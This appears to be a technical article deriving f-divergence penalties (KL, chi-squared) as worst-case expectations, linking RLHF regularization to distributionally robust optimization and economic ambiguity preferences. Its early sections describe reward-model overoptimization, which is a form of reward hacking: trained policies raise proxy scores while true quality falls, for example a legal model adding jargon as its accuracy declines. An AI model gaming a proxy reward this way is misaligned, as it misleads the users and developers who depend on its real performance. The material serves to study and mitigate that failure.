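# f-Divergence Penalties as Worst-Case Expectations: KL, Chi-Squared and Reward-Model Error

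## Reward models, reference policies and divergences

An f-divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Engineers who train language models on human preferences subtract an f-divergence, most often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, from the training objective to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. Statisticians and operations researchers use f-divergences to bound how wrong a trusted probability distribution might be. Convex duality, which rewrites a convex minimization problem as a maximization problem, turns both uses into games against an imaginary adversary. The adversary changes probabilities in one game and rewards in the other. The second game matters for language models because the reward they train on is only an estimate.

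### From preferences to a penalized objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps: supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning (*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning on example responses produces the reference policy, π0. A policy is a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt, so π0 gives the fine-tuned model's probability of producing each response.

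For the second step, developers sample pairs of responses from π0 and ask annotators which of the two they prefer. They then assume that every response y has a true reward r*(y), and that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r*(y) − r*(y′))))

A reward gap of 1 means that annotators pick the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Nobody observes r*, so developers train a neural network, the reward model, to find the function r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable, called the proxy reward. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so the data determine r̂ only up to a constant for each prompt.

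In the third step, training searches for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π0)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and the coefficient β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give this as the classical objective. The same KL term appears in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) discuss in *f-GRPO & Beyond* and that developers also use on mathematics and code, where a checker can supply the reward. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: π(y) is proportional to π0(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β). Training multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential of its proxy reward, and a small β makes that exponential steep.

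### Why errors grow away from the reference policy

Write the reward error as δ = r̂ − r*, positive where the proxy overrates a response. The average error that a policy meets is

E_π[δ] = E_π0[(π/π0) · δ]

The factor π/π0 is the density ratio, the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose π0 gives some response once in 10,000 samples and r̂ overrates it by 5. This error adds 0.0005 to the average error under π0. A dataset of 1,000 pairs most likely does not contain the response, so the fitting step would not correct the mistake. If training makes that response half of the model's output, the density ratio is 5,000 and the contribution to the average error rises to 2.5.

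Training also doesn't weight the errors evenly. It raises the probability of responses with high r̂, and some of those have high r̂ because δ is large. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three responses. Their probabilities under π0 are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes acceptability with a spurious score that makes the third response rank highest. Under π0 the proxy looks fine, since it ranks the two common responses correctly and correlates positively with acceptability. A policy that fully maximizes the proxy gives only the third response, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

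Hand-written rewards fail in the same way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator whose designer wants short commutes and rewards average vehicle speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When a learning algorithm optimizes speed, this correlation breaks down, and commutes become longer than under the ordinary driving policy.

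An inaccurate proxy does not always do harm, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an r̂ that equals r* plus a nonzero constant. Every score is wrong, but selecting by r̂ does no harm because the ranking is still correct. The harm depends on whether δ is large on the responses that optimization favors.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward r̂ keeps rising while the true reward r* falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by replacing human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels. They could then measure r* directly while optimizing r̂.

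The gold score first rose and then fell. Under best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, it followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of KL(π‖π0) and a and b are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(a − b log d). In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It changed how far the policy moved from π0 but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

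How far the policy can usefully move from π0 depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in an idealized model with normally distributed rewards, the gain over π0 grows at most like the square root of min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence allowed from π0 and M is the number of comparisons. Increasing K beyond roughly log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and this 500-fold increase justifies at most about 6 extra nats of KL (nats are the units of KL when it is computed with natural logarithms). For their smallest proxy model, a square-root-of-log curve fitted the best achievable gold score with an R² of 0.992, and a plain logarithm fitted it with an R² of 0.990. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the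 evidence for the square root.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal-reasoning model through GRPO training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, the model cited more and used more legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 0.43. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007, but this figure should not be compared with those of Gao and colleagues because it is probably an average over tokens. A KL divergence of 0.007 over whole responses would limit the change in any event's probability to about six percentage points, too little to explain the drop in accuracy by step 45.

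### f-divergences, KL and chi-squared

Take two distributions Q and P, and a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence of Q from P is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)]

where dQ/dP is the density ratio. If Q equals P, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. The ratio always averages to 1 under P, and since f is convex the average of f cannot fall below f(1), so the divergence is never negative. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study the RLHF objective with any such divergence in place of KL.

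KL is the f-divergence with f(t) = t log t, and chi-squared, written χ², is the one with f(t) = (t − 1)². Both are easier to remember as averages of the density ratio π/π0 or its logarithm over the new policy's responses. KL(π‖π0) is the average of log(π/π0), and χ²(π‖π0) is the average of π/π0, minus 1.

Suppose there are only two responses, a rare one with probability 0.01 under π0 and a common one with probability 0.99. If π raises the rare response's probability to 0.10, the density ratios π/π0 are 10 for the rare response and 0.909 for the common one.

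- KL = 0.10 · log 10 + 0.90 · log 0.909 = 0.144
- χ² = 0.01 · (10 − 1)² + 0.99 · (0.909 − 1)² = 0.818

If π instead gives the rare response half the time, KL rises to 1.61, about 11 times its previous value, and χ² rises to 24.3, about 30 times its previous value. Chi-squared therefore penalizes π much more heavily than KL does for often giving a response that π0 almost never gives.

The order of the arguments matters because KL(π0‖π) differs from KL(π‖π0). In the first case above, KL(π0‖π) is 0.071. The names for the two orders are inconsistent in the literature. Wu and colleagues call KL(π‖π0) the reverse KL, while Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, call it the forward KL. Below, the policy, or the adversary's distribution, always comes first.

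Papers differ on whether the chi-squared divergence includes a factor of one half. The definition above omits it, as do Wu and colleagues, Haldar and colleagues, and the survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Huang and colleagues include it, using f(t) = ½(t − 1)², as do Duchi and Namkoong (2016) in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. A coefficient β on the halved divergence equals β/2 on the full one, and a limit of ρ on the halved divergence is a limit of 2ρ on the full one. Results below from the two papers that include the half are restated for the full divergence.

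### The convex conjugate

Every convex f has a partner, its convex conjugate:

f*(s) = the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0

If t is a density ratio, s is a payment per unit of t, and f(t) is the cost of reaching t, then f*(s) is the largest net profit, st − f(t), available at payment s.

For KL, setting the derivative of st − t log t to zero gives t = e^(s−1), and therefore f*(s) = e^(s−1). For χ², the derivative of st − (t − 1)² is zero at t = 1 + s/2. A density ratio cannot be negative, so this solution is valid only when s ≥ −2, which gives f*(s) = s + s²/4. When s < −2, the maximum is at t = 0, and f*(s) = −1.

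The two conjugates are close at s = 2, where KL gives 2.7 and χ² gives 3. At s = 10 they are 8,103 and 35. KL penalizes large density ratios less than χ² does, but its conjugate is much larger at large s. This difference will matter a great deal once s stands for a change in the reward.

Kuhn and colleagues give e^s − 1 as the conjugate for KL because they start from f(t) = t log t − t + 1. The extra terms, −t + 1, average to zero over probability distributions, so they change the conjugate but not the divergence. Taking the conjugate twice returns the original function: f(t) is the largest value of st − f*(s) over s. This lets us write a divergence penalty on probabilities as a maximization over s.

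### Ambiguity sets, balls and penalties

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the outcome probabilities are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies an ambiguity set, the collection of distributions that might be true, and picks the decision with the best worst-case expectation over that set. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Many later ambiguity sets are balls containing every distribution Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, where P is the trusted distribution, often that of the observed data, and ρ is the radius. An ambiguity set can also contain reward functions, if the decision-maker is uncertain about those.

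In the ball form the adversary moves freely up to the radius and not beyond it. The penalty form has no wall, and the adversary instead pays λ for each unit of divergence. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for trading a constraint against a price, connects them. For a reward r and a radius ρ > 0,

min E_Q[r] subject to D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ

equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of { min over Q of (E_Q[r] + λ D_f(Q‖P)) − λρ }

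The best λ is the rate at which the worst-case expectation falls as the ball's radius grows. If λ is 3, widening the radius by 0.01 lowers the worst case by about 0.03. If the ball is already large enough for the adversary to do the most damage possible, λ is 0.

The match between λ and ρ depends on the reward function, so the same λ corresponds to a different radius when r changes. The same is true for policies. Aouad and colleagues use both a KL budget K and a KL penalty, and one can translate between the two for a given r̂. But doubling every proxy reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a fixed β does not guarantee a fixed distance from π0.

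### Two adversaries

Everything after this depends on whose probabilities the divergence restrains.

The divergence can restrain an adversary that leaves the rewards fixed but makes bad outcomes more likely, by penalizing it for moving away from the trusted distribution. Duchi and Namkoong, for instance, choose a model's parameters to minimize the loss under the worst reweighting of the training examples within a χ² ball. A KL penalty leads to an exponential average of the rewards, and a χ² penalty leads, under a condition, to their mean minus a multiple of their variance.

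The penalty can instead apply to the agent's policy π, as in RLHF. The adversary then changes the rewards rather than the policy's probabilities, and the conjugate f* determines the penalty for each change. If a policy puts extra weight on one response, the adversary described by Brekelmans and colleagues lowers the reward for that response. The lowered reward corresponds to a possible r*, and the size of the reduction corresponds to a possible δ.

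The two coefficients have opposite effects on their adversaries. A larger λ penalizes probability shifts more heavily and weakens the first adversary, while a larger β reduces the penalty on reward changes and strengthens the second, so a heavily penalized policy has to hold up against larger reward errors. A formula from one game therefore cannot be applied unchanged to the other. "Mean minus variance" describes an adversary under a χ² penalty, but an engineer who puts a χ² penalty on a language model is penalizing the policy.

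## How a divergence penalty becomes a worst-case expectation

Take the adversary who leaves the rewards alone and changes the probabilities. Write X for the reward of an outcome and P for the trusted distribution over outcomes. The adversary looks for the distribution Q that solves

min over Q of { E_Q[X] + λ D_f(Q‖P) }

With a million possible outcomes, searching over Q means choosing a million probabilities. Convex duality reduces this to a search for one number, which has an explicit formula under a KL penalty.

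### The variational formula for f-divergences

Since f(t) is the largest value of st − f*(s) over s, we have f(t) ≥ st − f*(s) for every s. Pick any function g of the outcomes. At each outcome, let t be the density ratio dQ/dP and let s be the value of g. Averaging the inequality under P gives

D_f(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[g] − E_P[f*(g)]

The density ratio has turned the average of g into an average under Q. The two sides are equal when g is f′(dQ/dP), the slope of f at the density ratio. Hence

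D_f(Q‖P) = sup over g of { E_Q[g] − E_P[f*(g)] }

This is the variational formula. It uses "sup" (least upper bound) rather than "max" because the best g may be unbounded, and the usual statement allows only bounded functions. Kuhn and colleagues prove the formula for general distributions. The delicate step is showing that choosing the best s separately at each outcome still gives a legitimate function g.

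In the earlier two-response example, P gives the rare response probability 0.01, Q gives it 0.10, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.144. If g is 2 on the rare response and 1 on the common one, then with f*(s) = e^(s−1) the right-hand side of the formula is 1.1 − 1.017 = 0.083, a valid but loose lower bound. The best choice is g = 1 + log(dQ/dP), which is 3.30 on the rare response and 0.905 on the common one, and it gives 1.144 − 1 = 0.144.

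### The dual of the penalty

To bring in the reward, choose g = (ν − X)/λ, where ν is any number. The inequality becomes, after multiplying by λ and rearranging,

E_Q[X] + λ D_f(Q‖P) ≥ ν − λ E_P[f*((ν − X)/λ)]

Only the left-hand side depends on Q. Every ν therefore gives a floor that the adversary cannot get below, whatever Q they choose. The dual problem is to find the highest floor:

min over Q of { E_Q[X] + λ D_f(Q‖P) } = max over ν of { ν − λ E_P[f*((ν − X)/λ)] }

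Why does the highest floor touch the minimum? Differentiate the right-hand side with respect to ν and set the result to zero:

E_P[(f*)′((ν − X)/λ)] = 1

Because f* is a supremum over density ratios t ≥ 0, it never decreases, so its slope (f*)′ is never negative. At the best ν, these slopes average to 1 under P, so they are the density ratio of a distribution Q to P. The inequality above holds with equality for this Q. So ν is the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the adversary's probabilities sum to 1.

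This argument assumes that f* is differentiable everywhere and that some ν attains the maximum. Both hold for KL and χ² when there are finitely many outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Variance Minimization* (Birrell, 2020) finds a worst-case distribution of the same form, P reweighted by (f*)′, for a harder problem in which the adversary also gains from raising the variance.

### The ball form, and when duality is exact

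An adversary who may move freely within a radius ρ needs a second multiplier, the price λ from the previous section. Combining the two gives

min of E_Q[X] subject to D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ

equals

max over λ ≥ 0 and ν of { ν − λρ − λ E_P[f*((ν − X)/λ)] }

The second expression never exceeds the first. This property, weak duality, follows from the same inequality as before. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two expressions are equal, which is strong duality, when the radius is positive, f is continuous at 1, and the mean reward under P is not +∞. KL and χ² meet the condition on f. Birrell states the result for unbounded rewards too, which matters because real losses often have no upper limit.

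The condition ρ > 0 matters because the dual can give the wrong value at ρ = 0. Suppose very bad rewards become rare so slowly that E_P[exp(−X/λ)] is infinite for every λ. The dual then gives −∞ at every radius. This is correct for a KL ball of any positive radius, but at radius zero the ball contains only P, so the worst-case expectation is the ordinary mean.

Some divergences let the adversary give positive probability to outcomes that P rules out. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any event, allows this because its f grows only linearly in t. An adversary with a total-variation budget can therefore put a little probability on a disaster that never occurs under P. For KL and χ², f grows faster than linearly, so the divergence is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to an outcome that P rules out. The guarantee from a KL or χ²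 ball therefore covers errors in the probabilities of outcomes that P allows, but not outcomes that P wrongly rules out.

### The KL case, step by step

For KL, f*(s) = e^(s−1), and the dual is

max over ν of { ν − λ E_P[exp((ν − X)/λ − 1)] }

Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(ν/λ − 1) · E_P[exp(−X/λ)] = 1. Taking logarithms,

ν = λ − λ log E_P[exp(−X/λ)]

At this ν the expectation in the dual equals 1, so the value is ν − λ:

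min over Q of { E_Q[X] + λ KL(Q‖P) } = −λ log E_P[exp(−X/λ)]

Probabilists usually call this the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and physicists know it as the Gibbs variational principle. The worst-case distribution multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(−X/λ) and rescales:

Q(x) = P(x) · exp(−X(x)/λ) / E_P[exp(−X/λ)]

If V is the value of the game, the density ratio is exp((V − X)/λ), so the adversary raises the probability of every outcome with reward below V and lowers the probability of every outcome with reward above V.

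The Donsker–Varadhan formula also exists as a formula for the divergence itself:

KL(Q‖P) = sup over g of { E_Q[g] − log E_P[e^g] }

Kuhn and colleagues derive this formula by noticing that adding a constant to g leaves the set of allowed functions unchanged, so one can optimize over the constant first. When g is imperfect, this formula gives a better bound than the general one. In the two-response example, let g be 2 on the rare response and 0 on the common one. The general formula gives −0.19, which is useless as a lower bound because the true quantity is never negative. This formula gives 0.138, close to the true value of 0.144.

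Now take a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and set λ = 10.

- E_P[exp(−X/10)] = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · e^(−1) = 0.4311
- V = −10 · log 0.4311 = 8.41
- Q(reward 0) = 0.1 / 0.4311 = 0.232, and Q(reward 10) = 0.768

The adversary more than doubles the chance of getting nothing, from 10% to 23%. The worst-case expectation, which is the expected reward under Q, is 7.68. The penalized value V is 8.41. The difference of 0.73 is the penalty, which is KL(Q‖P), 0.0734, multiplied by the penalty coefficient of 10.

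The second number is also the answer to a ball problem. For KL the ball dual needs only a search over λ:

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−X/λ)] − λρ }

With ρ = 0.0734, this expression is 7.16 at λ = 5, 7.68 at λ = 10 and 7.27 at λ = 20. The maximum is at λ = 10, as expected. For a given reward, each λ corresponds to exactly one radius ρ, and vice versa, up to the radius at which the worst outcome becomes certain. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) explains why in its appendix: as 1/λ increases, KL(Q‖P) rises at a rate of 1/λ times the variance of X under Q, so it keeps rising unless X is constant.

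### Mean, variance and skewness

For large λ, the KL value has a simple approximation. The logarithm of E_P[exp(−X/λ)] is the cumulant generating function of X, and its power series gives

−λ log E_P[exp(−X/λ)] = mean − variance/(2λ) + κ₃/(6λ²) − …

where κ₃, the third cumulant, is the average of (X − mean)³ under P. It is negative when rewards have a long tail on the low side.

In the example, the mean and variance are both 9. The first two terms give 9 − 0.45 = 8.55, while the exact value is 8.41. The third cumulant is −72, and its term subtracts another 0.12, which brings the approximation to 8.43, so most of the error in "mean minus variance" comes from skewness.

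The error changes sign when the skewness is reversed. A reward of 8 with probability 0.9 and 18 with probability 0.1 has the same mean and variance, so the two-term approximation is again 8.55, but the exact value is now 8.65. A KL adversary does more harm to a decision with a small chance of a large loss than to one with a small chance of a large gain, even if their variances are equal. With a χ² penalty, the two-term form is exact under a condition on the size of λ, so the adversary does the same harm to both decisions.

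The approximation gets worse quickly as λ falls:

| λ | Exact value | Mean − variance/(2λ) | Worst-case probability of reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.954 | 8.955 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 8.414 | 8.550 | 0.232 |
| 5 | 7.530 | 8.100 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 2.302 | 4.500 | 0.9996 |

At λ = 1 the adversary makes the bad outcome almost certain. Adding the third term of the series would give −7.5, although no outcome has a reward below 0. The series is useful when λ is at least comparable to the range of the rewards, but misleading when λ is much smaller. The exact formula holds for any positive λ, and it approaches the mean as λ grows and the lowest possible reward as λ shrinks to zero.

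### The KL dual in robust planning

In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use the ball dual to plan when the environment's dynamics are uncertain. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and a simulator gives a trusted distribution over the next state for each state and action. The real environment may differ from the simulator, so the planner puts a KL ball of radius ρ around each of these distributions.

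Ordinary value iteration computes the worth of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, and repeats this until the numbers settle. The robust version replaces the average with its worst case:

new value = reward + γ · max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ }

Here V is the current estimate of the next state's value, P is the next-state distribution estimated from simulator samples, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The dual reduces each update from a search over all distributions in the ball to a search over one number per state and action.

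The radius ρ has a natural upper limit. Making an outcome of probability p certain requires a KL divergence of log(1/p), so once ρ reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability, the adversary can always send the agent to the worst reachable next state. In the earlier example, this happens at log 10 = 2.30. Wang and colleagues prove that robust planning then reduces to finding the policy with the best worst path. The number of samples needed, up to logarithmic factors, is the number of state-action pairs divided by p_min. This bound doesn't depend on an accuracy target, because the worst path depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The samples must therefore include the rarest transitions, but the planner need not estimate their probabilities.

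At the other extreme, when ρ is smaller than both p_min and (1 − γ)², their upper bound on the number of samples needed is of the same order as the optimal number for ordinary reinforcement learning. Protection against small errors in the dynamics therefore requires essentially no extra data. Between the two extremes, their upper and lower bounds do not always match, so exactly how much data robustness requires there is still unknown.

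### Multiplier and variational preferences

Economists arrived at the same penalized minimum from a different direction. In 2001 Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed it as a description of a decision-maker who has a best guess about the probabilities but does not fully trust it. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, writes their criterion as

min over Q of { E_Q[u] + θ KL(Q‖P) }

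where u is the utility of the outcome and θ plays the part of λ. Choices that follow this rule are multiplier preferences. A large θ means strong trust in P, and an infinite θ gives ordinary expected utility. The ball form has its own name, constraint preferences, but economists mostly use the penalty because it is easier to compute with. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, connect several such games against an adversary to maxmin expected utility, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected utility over a set of distributions.

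Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, put both rules into one family:

min over Q of { E_Q[u] + c(Q) }

The function c is the adversary's penalty for choosing Q. It represents the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Setting c to θ KL(Q‖P) gives multiplier preferences, while setting it to zero inside a set of distributions and infinity outside gives maxmin expected utility. Every f-divergence penalty, including χ², also belongs to this family.

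Strzalecki proved a theorem that shows what is special about KL. If at least three separate events matter to the decision-maker, multiplier preferences, which use a KL penalty, are exactly the variational preferences that obey Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. This principle says that if two options have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, those shared consequences should not affect the choice between them.

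In the proof, the exponential comes from two requirements on the ranking. Adding a constant k to every utility adds k to the worst case, whatever the cost function, so it must leave the ranking unchanged. The sure-thing principle, together with the other axioms, implies that the ranking must also come from an average E_P[φ(u)] for some increasing function φ. Both requirements hold only if, for every k, φ(x + k) is a positive multiple of φ(x) plus a constant. Among the functions that the axioms allow, only straight lines and the negative exponential −exp(−x/θ) have this property. Straight lines give expected utility, and the exponential gives the KL penalty. A decision-maker who uses a χ² penalty instead sometimes violates the sure-thing principle.

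### Fear of a wrong model, or ordinary risk aversion?

One objection to this reading of the theorem is that "fear of a wrong model" might be only another name for risk aversion, if the two never lead to different choices. The value −θ log E_P[exp(−u/θ)] rises and falls with E_P[−exp(−u/θ)], which is plain expected utility with a more sharply curved utility function and no adversary. In the example above, the gamble is worth 8.41 to a person who distrusts the 0.9 and uses θ = 10, so that person would take a sure reward of 8.5 instead. Someone who trusts the 0.9 completely but has the utility function −exp(−x/10) would do the same, and the two would agree about every other gamble of this kind.

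Strzalecki states the problem and credits earlier writers, going back to 1973, with noticing it. Control engineers also knew a version of it. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, refer to a long-known connection between robust control, which guards against errors in the model, and risk-sensitive control, which takes the model as given and penalizes variability.

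In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, there are two urns of 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has an unknown mix of the two colors. Most people are indifferent between betting on red and black in either urn, but prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. Expected utility with a single assignment of probabilities can't explain this preference, because indifference between the colors implies that each has a probability of one half in both urns, which would make the two urns equally good bets.

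A KL adversary can explain the preference for the known urn. Suppose a winning bet pays 10, a losing bet pays 0, θ is 10 and utility equals the payoff. The adversary cannot change the odds of the known urn, so a bet on it is worth 5. On the unknown urn, the adversary shifts probability toward whichever color loses, which raises the chance of losing from 50% to 73% and makes the bet worth −10 · log(0.5 + 0.5 · e^(−1)) = 3.80. A person who trusts all the probabilities but is risk-averse, with utility −exp(−x/10), values both bets at 3.80 and so has no preference between the urns.

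Strzalecki also proposes a way to measure θ. First ask a person what sure amount they find as good as the bet on the known urn, which determines the curvature of u. Then ask the same about the bet on the unknown urn, which determines θ. In the example, answers of 5 and 3.80 would imply a linear utility and θ = 10. Like β, θ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, which here is the scale of u.

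The objection therefore holds only when all the gambles depend on the same distrusted probabilities. In that case, the person's choices can't distinguish the two motives. Distinguishing them requires a comparison gamble that the person trusts more, though its odds need not be known. Strzalecki proves another version of the theorem with two sources of uncertainty, neither with objective probabilities, toward which the person has different attitudes.

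Even choices between Ellsberg's urns don't clearly show what kind of distrust lies behind them. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, argue that the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues and of Strzalecki express doubt about the prior, the weights that a decision-maker puts on several candidate models. The 2001 proposal grew out of a different concern, that each candidate model might itself be wrong. Suppose one model gives a project a 90% chance of success and another gives it 50%. An adversary who can change only the weights can push the chance no lower than 50%, but one who can change the models' own predictions can push it lower, for example to 30%. Hansen and Sargent propose cost functions that separate the two kinds of doubt, so that a decision-maker can guard against either or both.

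## When a chi-squared penalty equals mean minus variance

Under a χ² penalty, the worst-case expectation is exactly mean minus variance, as long as no reward is too far above the mean. If one is, the formula relies on negative probabilities and can give a value below the worst possible outcome. Under a KL penalty, mean minus variance is only the beginning of an infinite series.

### The penalty form

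The adversary now solves

min over Q of { E_Q[X] + λ χ²(Q‖P) }

Write the density ratio dQ/dP as 1 + h. Then h is the relative change in an outcome's probability, so h = 0.5 makes the outcome 50% more likely. Probabilities sum to 1 under both distributions, which means that h averages to zero under P. With m for the mean E_P[X], the two parts of the objective become

E_Q[X] = m + E_P[h · (X − m)]

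χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[h²]

The adversary therefore wants to make h(X − m) + λh² as small as possible at each outcome. This is a quadratic in h with its lowest point at h = −(X − m)/(2λ), where it equals −(X − m)²/(4λ). These values of h average to zero without any further adjustment, so the constraint on the probabilities holds, and the answer is

min over Q of { E_Q[X] + λ χ²(Q‖P) } = E_P[X] − Var_P(X)/(4λ)

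with the worst-case density ratio

dQ/dP = 1 − (X − E_P[X])/(2λ)

The earlier gamble pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its mean and variance are both 9, so with λ = 5 its value is 9 − 9/20 = 8.55. The density ratio is 1.9 at reward 0 and 0.9 at reward 10, which raises the chance of a zero reward from 10% to 19%. The mirror-image gamble, which pays 8 with probability 0.9 and 18 otherwise, is also worth 8.55, although under a KL penalty the two gambles' values differ.

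The variance is subtracted when an adversary changes the probabilities, but added when the χ² penalty restrains the agent's own policy.

### The ball form subtracts the standard deviation

Suppose instead that the adversary may choose any Q with χ²(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the damage:

E_P[h · (X − m)] ≥ −√(E_P[h²] · Var_P(X)) ≥ −√(ρ · Var_P(X))

Both inequalities become equalities when h is a negative multiple of X − m and uses up the whole radius. Hence

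min of E_Q[X] subject to χ²(Q‖P) ≤ ρ

equals

E_P[X] − √(ρ · Var_P(X))

The worst-case distributions are the same as before, with λ = √Var_P(X)/(2√ρ). In the example, ρ = 0.09 corresponds to λ = 5, and the worst-case mean is 9 − √0.81 = 8.1. Adding the penalty of 5 · 0.09 gives back 8.55.

The two forms can rank decisions differently because the penalty form subtracts a multiple of the variance and the ball form subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. If every reward doubles, the penalty form subtracts four times as much and the ball form twice as much. A given divergence lowers the expected reward more when the rewards are more spread out. The penalty per unit of divergence stays fixed at λ, so the adversary in the penalty form then moves further from P, to a divergence of Var_P(X)/(4λ²), whereas the ball form limits the divergence to a fixed radius.

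### Negative probabilities

So far nothing has stopped the density ratio from going below zero. It stays nonnegative only if

X ≤ E_P[X] + 2λ

for every outcome that P allows. This is the condition for the penalty formula to be exact. It restricts only the upside: rewards may lie any distance below the mean. In the ball form the condition becomes ρ ≤ Var_P(X)/(max X − E_P[X])².

Here is a case that violates it. A gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and λ = 2. The mean is 1 and the variance is 9, so the formula gives

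1 − 9/8 = −0.125

But the gamble's reward is never below 0, and the penalty is never negative, so no adversary can push the value below 0. The density ratio at reward 10 would be 1 − 9/4 = −1.25, giving this outcome a probability of −0.125.

A real adversary can't lower a probability below zero. The most they can do is remove the good outcome, which leaves a certain reward of 0 and gives a divergence of 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.111. With λ = 2, the true robust value is 0 + 2 · 0.111 = 0.222. The formula is exact for this gamble when λ is at least 4.5, and at λ = 4.5 both calculations give 0.5.

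The general solution cuts the straight line off at zero:

dQ/dP = max(0, (κ − X)/(2λ))

The number κ is chosen so that the ratios average to 1, and in the example it is 4.44. The outcomes the adversary removes correspond to the flat part of the χ² conjugate, where s < −2.

When a reward distribution has no upper limit, the χ² formula is not exact at any λ, though the error is tiny when λ is large and high rewards are rare. For a normal distribution, "mean minus variance" is therefore only an approximation under χ², but the worst case under a KL penalty is exactly the mean minus Var_P(X)/(2λ), because all the cumulants after the variance are zero.

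The claim that a χ² adversary ignores skewness also depends on this condition. At λ = 2, the gamble with a small chance of getting nothing is worth 7.875, which matches the formula. Its mirror image violates the condition and is worth 8.222. So a strong χ² adversary, like a KL adversary, does less harm to a decision with a small chance of a large gain than to its mirror image.

### Preferring less to more

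In the example above, the variance formula gives the gamble a value of −0.125 and a sure reward of 0 a value of 0. Someone who follows the formula would turn down a free 10% chance of winning 10.

To see when this happens, raise the reward of one outcome with probability p by a small amount ε. The mean rises by pε and the variance by about 2pε(X − m), so the formula's value changes by

pε · (1 − (X − m)/(2λ))

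The factor in brackets is the density ratio. Whenever the formula would assign an outcome a negative probability, raising the reward in that outcome would also lower the mean-minus-variance value, so a single condition rules out both problems.

Economists had long known about the second problem, because investors have used mean-variance criteria since Harry Markowitz's work on portfolios in the 1950s. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) illustrates it with four equally likely states. One prospect pays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other pays 1, 2, 3 and 5. With λ = 1/4, the mean-variance score is 1.25 for the first and 0.5625 for the second, although the second pays more in the fourth state and the same in the others.

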